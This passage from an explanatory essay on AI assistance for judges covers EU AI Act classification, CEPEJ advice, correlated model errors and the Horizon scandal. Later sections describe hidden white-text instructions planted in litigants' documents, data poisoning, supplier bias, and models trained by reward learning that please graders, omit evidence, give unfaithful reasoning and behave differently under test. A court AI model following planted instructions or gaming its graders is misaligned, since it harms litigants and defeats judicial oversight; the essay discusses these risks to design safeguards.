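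A court that wanted to try the agentic referee could first measure how much judges defer to it. The court could take old motions with known answers, add wrong AI rulings to some of them, and give the motions to judges along with the parties' objections. Half the judges would see the AI's rulings, and half would see only the parties' arguments. If the first group decided many more motions wrongly, the court should withhold the AI's ruling until the judge has decided the disputed points. The parties would then have to argue about the request itself instead of attacking the AI's reasoning. This would take the judge almost no extra time, since Schwartz's proposal already requires an independent decision on everything the parties dispute.

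## What do European rules allow AI to do for a judge?

Judges in the European Union may use AI, but many of the tools that would help them most will soon come with extra legal duties. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by risk. A "high-risk" system is legal if its supplier and the organisation using it meet certain requirements.

Under point 8(a) of Annex III to the Act, this category includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular set of facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat these tasks as alternatives, so a system that helps with only one is still high-risk. Point 8(a) also covers similar tools in out-of-court procedures with a binding result. An AI arbitrator like the American Arbitration Association's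 would therefore be high-risk in the EU, but an AI that helped a mediator suggest a voluntary settlement would not.

The reasons are in recital 61, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. AI in court could affect democracy, the rule of law, and the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. *Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation of Judicial Cooperation* also lists the presumption of innocence and the right of defence as rights at stake. According to *Recital 61*, AI may support judges but not replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, fall outside the category.

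A system remains high-risk even if a human makes the decision. The Commission explains that human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a supplier cannot avoid those duties by promising oversight. Point 8(a) regulates the moderate version of neutral AI fact-finding, in which the AI helps before the verdict and the judge decides.

### The exceptions

Under article 6(3), a supplier can take a system out of the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions:

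- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, such as the style of a written judgment.
- It looks for patterns in completed human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by indexing the file.

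The supplier decides whether a condition applies, and must document its reasons and register the system. No exception applies if the system profiles people, for example by predicting a witness's honesty from her past.

The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. A tool that checks a person's work and offers a substantially different answer does not count as having "improved" it. The third exception applies only after the human assessment is complete, so it might not cover software like China's, which warns judges when a draft judgment departs from established patterns. A supplier also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess their combined effect on the decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

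### Five tools under the draft guidelines

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that national regulators are likely to follow it.

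| What the tool does | Position in the draft | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the case file | High-risk, with no exception | Only polishing the style of the judge's own text |
| Groups similar claims by their facts | Can be exempt as preparation | Also suggesting text for the decision, based on earlier outcomes |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside the category | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it |
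| Searches the transcript of a hearing | Outside the category | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
| Lists factual questions that the judge's draft overlooks | Exempt as an improvement to completed work | Suggesting answers or assessing credibility |

The rule on drafting covers even AI that drafts payment orders for undisputed debts, the sort of procedure Estonia wanted to automate further. The Commission's reason is that the draft is very close to the decision.

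A tool that handles similar claims could be exempt if it only sorts appeals, as one of the German projects does, but probably not if it also assembles passages for the judgment, as another does. This distinction is reasonable, although a claim sorted into the wrong group may still fail before a judge has thought about it.

The exemption for overlooked questions applies only after the judge has drafted the decision. Such a check might have caught the impossible dates in the Outreau case. But in a civil case, a judge who learns at that stage that nobody asked about the slope of the drain may have to reopen the hearing. An AI would be more useful if it worked through the Relationstechnik before the hearing and showed which disputed facts matter. That tool would probably be high-risk, because it tests each party's story against the law. The draft rules therefore make it easier to give a judge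 help late in the case than early.

An AI investigator would almost certainly be high-risk, since it has to assess the facts to decide where to look next. If it worked for a French investigating judge, the Act's law enforcement rules could also apply, because the Commission counts judicial authorities in criminal matters as law enforcement authorities too.

AI used by a court-appointed expert may also be high-risk. The Commission thinks such an expert can act on the court's behalf when working within the court's mandate and under its procedural control. This would support the broader reading of the Act in C-245/25, the pending Bulgarian case, though the Commission says only that it applies "in some cases". An expert hired by one party does not act for the court.

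### What a chronology can leave out

The draft's treatment of chronologies is the hardest part to defend. Suppose the file on the damp cellar contains 400 dated events, and an AI picks 30 for a chronology. It lists the sealing of the walls in May, the first damp patch in October and the owner's complaint in November. Each entry is accurate and links to a document. But the AI omits the drainage contractor's April message warning the owner that the pipe was too shallow, because the message mentions neither the walls nor the builder. A judge reading this chronology could conclude that the builder's work caused the damp.

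The European Commission's draft places a chronology outside the high-risk category if the system works "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions" from the evidence. But choosing 30 events out of 400 requires evaluating them. The Commission seems to accept this elsewhere in the draft, where a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not count as performing a narrow procedural task, and a tool that selects the key arguments from a transcript may be high-risk. Selecting the key events from a file is much the same task.

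There are good reasons for the Commission's approach, though. Human clerks also leave things out of chronologies, and a judge can still open the file. The builder's lawyer has a strong incentive to mention the April message if it is in the file. A transcription error can also change a case, but the Commission accepts that risk and leaves transcription outside the high-risk category. If every tool that might influence a judgment were high-risk, even keyword search would qualify, and courts might stop using simple tools that save a lot of time.

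These reasons justify leaving a chronology tool outside point 8(a) if it lists every dated event and lets the judge filter the list. They are much weaker if the tool selects the events itself. A better rule would depend on whether the tool is meant to be complete. If it isn't, the supplier should at least have to register it and measure how often it omits an event that matters. At present the supplier would have to do neither, because a system outside point 8(a) does not need an exception.

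### Stricter rules for the neutral system

Point 8(a) doesn't cover AI that lawyers use to prepare a case, because lawyers don't act on behalf of the court. If the owner's AI advocate builds the same misleading chronology and the owner's lawyer files it, the rules for high-risk court tools don't apply. The neutral system therefore faces stricter rules than the partisan one.

The main argument for regulating a judge's AI more strictly than an advocate's is that the parties can dismiss a lawyer whose AI makes mistakes but cannot refuse the court's system. An advocate's chronology also goes to an opponent who will look for omissions, whereas a judge-side assistant's chronology may go only to the judge. Finally, lighter rules keep AI advocates cheap, which helps people who cannot afford a lawyer.

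An AI system that argues for one party can also distort a judgment. Suttle and Lillis found that stronger AI advocates can sway AI judges. If human judges are at all similar, some of the danger to a fair trial comes from the parties' own submissions. The difference in regulation could make this worse, because parties can adopt a new model on the day it comes out, while the court waits for paperwork and reads a growing number of AI-written submissions without AI help.

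Strict rules may also push judges towards tools that nobody has checked. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its supplier intends, and ordinary chatbots are not sold for deciding lawsuits. Under article 25 of the Act, a court that repurposes one for that work can take on the supplier's duties. But a judge who pastes the case file into a chatbot at home would be hard to catch, and that use would be worse for the parties than an official tool with slightly lighter rules.

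On balance, it makes sense to regulate the court's AI more heavily, mainly because no opponent checks it. But the Act classifies systems by what they do, regardless of who sees the output. Schwartz's agentic referee would be high-risk even though it would show its whole proposal to both sides and let them object, while a selective chronology that only the judge reads would not be. The Act would be better if it reduced some of the duties for systems whose output goes to the parties in time for them to answer it, because suppliers and courts would then have a reason to disclose.

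### What the duties would mean in court

The supplier of a high-risk system must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the system's life. The system's training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. In the cellar case, the data requirement should lead the supplier to check whether a maker of sealing compound had provided most of the examples of a sound wall.

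The system must also generate logs automatically. Courts and suppliers must store them for at least six months, which is far too short for a lawsuit that may last years. National law should require courts to keep the logs until the last appeal is over.

The rules on human oversight require the supplier to design the system so that the judge can understand its limits and override it. The judge must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. These requirements are sensible, but unless somebody tests the judges, a court could comply in full and still have judges who are able to override the system yet accept nearly every wrong suggestion.

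Some users must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty covers public bodies, so it will probably apply to courts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* says that the decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and that the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

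A builder who lost 40,000 euros could probably argue that the judgment affected a fundamental right, such as his right to property, but he would get the explanation only after losing. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also argues that article 86 matters only where EU data protection law does not already give a right to an explanation.

### The new dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including those for courts. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Suppliers that follow the official standards are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems was ready, the one on how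 suppliers manage quality.

A system already in use before December 2027 generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installed a judgment-drafting tool in November 2027 might therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. How often this happens will depend on whether regulators treat replacing the underlying model as a significant change. They probably should, because a new model can behave very differently even if the interface stays the same.

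The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in article 86. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start in December 2027. Until then, the right is unlikely to help anybody who loses in court.

### The Council of Europe's advice

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has more members, including the United Kingdom. Its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, advises courts but cannot bind them. Five members of CEPEJ's AI advisory board wrote *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which began as preparation for a consultation with France's highest civil and criminal court.

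The board separates help with writing from help with deciding. A judge who wants help with writing should first settle the essential points of the decision and enter them in a template. The AI drafts from the template using standard prompts, and somebody checks that the draft matches the judge's points. If the judge skips the first step, the AI should refuse to answer.

This is a better safeguard than telling judges to be careful, because the judge has to decide before seeing any suggestion. It resembles withholding the agentic referee's ruling until the judge has decided. But writing out the reasons is partly a test of the decision. A judge who cannot explain why the seal caused the damp may realise that it didn't. An AI can write convincing reasons for either answer, so a judge who leaves the writing to it would lose that warning.

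CEPEJ's board is more permissive than the Commission about AI that analyses the facts. It describes systems that cross-reference documents and report on specific points as "preparatory assistance". Under the EU's draft, a system that evaluated the case in this way would probably be high-risk, because preparation must not include assessment.

The board even raises the possibility of automating first decisions in standardised cases where the facts are clear and little money is at stake, since the loser could appeal. It also wants people to have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision. The two ideas are compatible only if anybody can opt out or have a human review the case. The option to appeal would not be enough for people who don't know how to do it, or whose appeal would cost more than the claim is worth.

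### Only judges may judge

The AI Act's list of banned practices does not include AI judges. Recital 61 says that the decision must remain human, but recitals help to interpret a law and do not create rules. National constitutions can be stricter. Article 92 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to the judges, and lawyers generally take this to mean human beings. An AI that gave judgment in the cellar case would breach Article 92 even if it were more accurate than any judge in the country.

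The rule still allows machines to do some court work other than judging. German courts already process payment orders automatically, but if the debtor objects, the dispute goes to a judge.

It is much harder to say how much help a judge can accept before the AI is exercising judicial power. If a judge reads an AI's draft for five minutes and signs it, the judge has still formally decided the case. German courts have long faced a similar problem, since they nearly always follow their own experts, yet nobody concludes that the experts are exercising judicial power. But a drafting system can answer every question in a case, including those an expert leaves to the judge.

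Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* starts from legal scholar Danielle Citron's 2008 argument that automated systems in effect delegate rulemaking power. A chronology tool shows how this could happen in court. An engineer at the supplier decides how closely an event must relate to the dispute for the tool to include it. That setting affects what judges know in thousands of cases, though no constitution gives the engineer judicial power. A useful test under article 92 might be whether the judge could have reached a different result from the material he or she read. A judge who saw only the 30 events would not meet that test, because he or she could not have found the drain.

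### May the parties see what the judge sees?

None of these rules clearly entitles the parties to read the assistant's output before the judgment. Article 26 of the AI Act requires courts to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, but not to show them what the system wrote. The logs are for the supplier, the court and the regulators. The Act does not require the court to mention a tool that is not high-risk, such as one that compiles a chronology. CEPEJ's board wants people to be able to learn of automated decisions and challenge them, but that does not cover a memo that a human judge reads before deciding.

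According to the Commission, under 2025 amendments to the EU's rules for out-of-court consumer disputes, parties must be told if automated means play a part in the decision and can ask for a human to review the outcome. A passenger might therefore have a clearer right to know about the software when complaining to an out-of-court body than when suing the airline.

Litigants may have to rely on older principles. Article 103 of the German Basic Law gives everyone the right to a hearing in court, and the French *contradictoire* principle requires that the parties can answer whatever the decision rests on. These principles may not cover a chronology, because a court could correctly reply that it contains no new evidence, since the parties have already seen every document in the file. But the builder can comment on the April message and still not know that the judge's summary omits it.

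The Mantovanelli case partly supports the builder. The European Court of Human Rights objected because the parents could not comment effectively on a report that was likely to dominate the decision. An AI's draft judgment might dominate it even more. But a human clerk's draft might too, and courts keep such drafts confidential because judges need to be able to try out an argument and abandon it without the losing party quoting it on appeal.

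It would probably be best to treat AI output about the facts differently from AI drafts of the reasons. The court would send the parties any chronology, summary of testimony or list of disputed points before the hearing and let them correct it. Draft reasons could stay private if the judge had settled the essential points first, as CEPEJ's board recommends. This would take little extra work, because the documents would already exist. The court would have to limit comments to mistakes and omissions, or the parties would soon be arguing about the chronology instead of the dispute itself.

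## What happens if many courts rely on the same AI?

Showing the parties what a judge's AI has written helps them catch mistakes in their own case. It helps much less with a mistake that the same AI repeats in thousands of cases, including in the court that hears the appeals.

Suppose a trial court and an appeal court each get 5% of cases wrong. Out of 10,000 cases, the trial court gets 500 wrong. If the two courts' mistakes are independent, the appeal court would notice all but 25 of those errors (5% of 500). If both courts rely on one model that errs in the same cases, the appeal court repeats all 500 mistakes. The model is then a single point of failure, a component whose error or corruption spoils every decision that depends on it.

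Human courts probably never get down to 0.25%, because judges share a legal education and reviewers sometimes follow the first judge, as at Outreau. Most losers also never appeal. If only one in ten people who wrongly lost appealed, even a perfect appeal court would leave 450 of the 500 mistakes uncorrected. A shared model that erred in 1% of cases would leave only 100, even if no appeal succeeded. A much more accurate AI could therefore be worth sharing, but it would matter a great deal who suffers from its remaining mistakes and whether anybody can find them.

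### Why a better algorithm can still do harm

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock like a disease.

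In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms take turns hiring one candidate each. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, rather than its own evaluator's independent opinion of who is best. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, they hire worse candidates overall than if both had used human evaluators.

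*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies this result to legal decision-makers, but the result fits courts less well than firms. The firms suffer because they compete for the same candidates, whereas courts in Hamburg and Munich decide different cases, and a more accurate model could help both. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the loss is limited in one type of market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare.

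A more relevant danger for courts is that the same people lose everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If three public bodies each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If they actually wrongly reject 20 in 1,000, the rate is 20 times what chance would produce.

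In experiments with credit and census data, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their overall accuracy was almost identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check on group averages could miss it. Building systems on one shared model had mixed effects on these shared failures, and in image tests it reduced them.

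Suppose a woman with a head injury tells her story out of order, and an AI that checks accounts for consistency rates her as unreliable. Among many human judges, she might find one who understands why. If the benefits agency, the tribunal and the family court all use the same AI, she may lose every time, and each decision will seem to confirm the others.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

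An appeal court could use a different model from the trial court, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. This is a problem for courts, which would presumably want the most accurate models.

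The pattern also appears in law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly because weak models outvoted strong ones. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote does not show which model to trust.

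AI models can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, and in the main test they were wrong in 9.1% of the cases where all nine agreed. Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice as independent, but the humans were annotators solving language puzzles, so court judges might differ.

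In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well newer models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together.

If two courts each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both err is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 5%, this gives the following results.

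| Correlation between the two courts' errors | Cases out of 10,000 that both get wrong |
|---|---|
| 0, as with independent courts | 25 |
| 0.07, as between frontier models and weaker open-weight models | about 58 |
| 0.56, as between frontier models from three companies | about 291 |
| 1, as when one model always errs in the same cases | 500 |

The correlations come from judging chatbot answers rather than lawsuits, so these figures are only a rough guide. They still suggest that a rival company's best model might miss more than half of the first model's mistakes. The weaker models look better in the table only because their error rate is also set at 5%. In the experiment they erred about a third of the time, so they would object to many correct decisions.

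*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors, even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence, because some answers may have leaked into the training data and a surprising event leads all forecasters to make the same error.

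Two of the researchers behind this work have since questioned how to measure monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that two unrelated models may both fail a question because it is hard. When they accounted for difficulty, much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a weakness that all the models shared would make a question look hard. When they studied OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, but adding other companies' models to the comparison revealed the similarity.

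Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. In the main test, that disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, so some of the correlation between models seems to be real and not just a result of hard cases. An appeal fails if both courts share a blind spot or if the case is just hard, but using a different model can help only with the blind spot.

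### The Post Office Horizon scandal

English courts have already relied on one faulty computer system in hundreds of cases. Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted, though in many cases no money was missing.

Until 1999, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that this rule "serves no useful purpose", and most of the people it consulted agreed with its proposal to repeal it. After Parliament repealed the rule, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

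Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that a defendant needs only a little contrary evidence to challenge this presumption, after which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reliable. But BCS, the professional body for IT, told the government that the defendants had struggled to get such evidence, including system logs and error reports, according to Computer Weekly.

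According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 people in the 11 years before. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* counts 736 prosecutions by the Post Office itself. A rise from about eight convictions a year to more than 50 should have made somebody suspect the software. But each court saw only one defendant and one set of accounts, and every conviction made the next defendant's denial harder to believe.

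Journalism and a civil lawsuit exposed the problem. Computer Weekly first reported it in 2009. More than 500 subpostmasters later sued the Post Office together, which let them share the cost of experts and compare their experiences. In December 2019, the judge found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024, but that did not settle every case. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions of subpostmasters brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits.

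The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on the presumption, but the government does not appear to have changed the law since. In a response, the research project Probable Futures argued that both the old rule and the presumption are outdated for probabilistic AI systems. An accounting program that works properly gives the right total, but an AI can work as its designers intended and still be wrong in 5% of cases. A court should therefore ask how often the AI errs in cases like the one being heard, rather than whether it was working.

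Horizon belonged to the prosecutor, which gave defendants an obvious reason to distrust it. People may be less suspicious of a system that belongs to the court, but court ownership doesn't make it reliable. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the courts service in England and Wales covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently missing.

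### Four routes to capture

Horizon's errors were accidental, though the Post Office defended the system for years. Someone could also distort a court's AI deliberately, and a system shared by many courts would be a more valuable target.

The supplier can influence decisions most directly, because one update can change the AI's behaviour in every court. Suppose a supplier with insurance companies among its customers makes the AI give slightly more weight to insurers' evidence, which changes the result in one case in 50. Over 100,000 insurance cases, 2,000 decisions would change, but each report would look reasonable on its own. The supplier's legal duties to test the system would help only if somebody outside the company checked the tests.

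The ministry that buys and configures the system could influence it without intervening in any individual case. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reported that the UK government had announced AI assistants for the Crown Courts and AI tools for judges in June 2026 to tackle record backlogs. Reducing backlogs is a legitimate aim, but the ministry responsible for the courts is also responsible for prisons. If it saved money by limiting how many lines of inquiry an AI could pursue, a prisoner who had to prove that guards ignored an alarm would be more likely to lose, even if nobody in the ministry intended this.

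People can influence the training data without access to the court's system. The maker of the sealing compound used in the damp cellar could publish hundreds of favourable test reports, hoping that AI developers would collect them. Past injustices can also distort the data. An AI trained on court records from the Horizon years, without the 2019 judgment, might learn that a shortfall shown by a computer is good evidence of theft.

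Litigants can also tailor their documents to the AI. The crudest method is to hide an instruction to it in a document, perhaps in white text on white. Courts could screen for that, but it would be much harder to stop litigants from learning through practice which arguments the AI favours. In Badhe's simulation of litigation, which counted settlements as half a win, an agent trained on 300 practice cases won 74% of the time, compared with 43% for an untrained agent based on GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because the simulated judge was very simple and another rating in the same paper ranked the trained agent near the bottom. But if every court used one AI, an insurer with thousands of cases a year could learn far more about it than a homeowner with one case.

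### Objectives that nobody chose

A neutral AI might also pursue an aim that neither its supplier nor the court intended. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a person or another program scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A model trained this way may learn to please its graders instead of doing what its users ask. Badhe notes that agents trained to maximise a reward often find loopholes that are technically allowed but socially harmful. A court's instructions may therefore not fully determine what its AI tries to do. If the graders had preferred decisive reports, for example, the AI might leave out the shallow drain even though the court had asked for all the evidence. Such omissions would sometimes hurt the owner and sometimes the builder, so a test for bias between the parties could miss them.

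The model's written reasoning might not reveal such an aim either, because the reasons an AI gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Courts should keep the reasoning logs, but an innocent-looking log would be weak evidence that the AI had considered everything fairly.

### Should the parties or a central body check the AI?

Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, find that courts mean different things when they call an AI reliable. Common-law courts want it to be accurate in the individual case, and depend on challenges from the parties and penalties for misuse. Chinese courts care more about reliability across the whole system, which they pursue through central oversight. Transparency in common-law courts lets the parties contest what the AI did, while in China it lets supervisors see what is happening.

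The difference is partly political, since many European courts that rely less on the parties still share the common-law countries' commitment to individual rights. It also affects how people see monoculture. If every court's AI gives the same answer, a supervisor who wants uniform decisions may see that as a success.

The Horizon cases show why checks by the parties are not enough. No defendant could see the other prosecutions, whereas a central body that compared them could have noticed the jump in convictions. But a body that can see and adjust every decision is a tempting target for capture, and the parties cannot expose a fault that only supervisors can see. Courts should therefore let the parties see what the AI did in their own case, and have an independent body with no power to change the results look for patterns across cases.

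### Would AI advocates be any more independent?

Opposing AI advocates may have these problems too, because they may run on the same model. In Badhe's simulation, every call to a language model used GPT-4o, whichever side the agent represented. Suppose a model does not know that water from a badly laid drain can come through a well-sealed wall. If the owner and the builder both use it, neither advocate will mention the possibility, and the judge may take their silence as agreement.

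The court's AI could make this worse. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A party might therefore gain by choosing an advocate built on the same model as the court's assistant.

Opposing advocates would still offer some protection, because they can expose evidence that one side would rather conceal. Two copies of a model with opposite instructions and different documents will look for different things. Even if the owner's copy omits the shallow drain, the builder's copy may report it because it helps the builder's case. But if both copies lack some relevant knowledge, the court needs a different model or a person to supply it, whichever procedure it uses.

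### Which safeguards would help?

Using several suppliers would help more against capture than against honest mistakes. In Kohli's test, models from the same family made errors that were only slightly more alike than those of models from different families. But a secret instruction in one company's system would not affect another company's. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual people, so courts should choose pairs of models that make mistakes in different cases rather than just buying two brands.

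Using several AI systems would be more useful if the court assigned cases to them at random, as the American disability agency generally does with its judges. Litigants could not easily tailor their arguments to a particular system, and the court could compare results. Suppose each of two systems handles 10,000 insurance cases, and insurers win 52% of the time with one and 50% with the other. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times, so somebody should investigate. The comparison would not reveal a bias if both systems favoured insurers equally. Some people would also lose because of which system they got, though they already run that risk with human judges.

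Published test results should show which cases each system gets wrong, as well as how many. If two systems are both 95% accurate, one can catch the other's errors only if they get different cases wrong. Testers should publish the results and retired test cases, but not the current ones. The test files should look like ordinary court files, because a model that has learned to produce what its graders reward might behave better if it recognises a test.

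Party access is the safeguard the Horizon defendants most clearly lacked. The parties should be able to see the logs and rerun the analysis, without having to prove a fault before they get the records that might reveal it. Courts should also keep a public list of confirmed errors, so that if the AI misread a type of delivery note in Leeds, a builder in Bristol can find out before his hearing.

Appeal to a human judge is the best protection against errors that all the models share, but only if the judge forms a provisional view from the original documents before seeing the AI's report. This would be expensive, and it would not help people who never appeal. Courts could also have judges re-decide 400 randomly chosen cases each year without AI. If the AI had got 5% of its cases wrong, the sample would contain about 20 mistakes. The judges would miss some of them, and a sample this small could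 easily miss a rare or subtle bias, but it would include people who had no idea anything had gone wrong.
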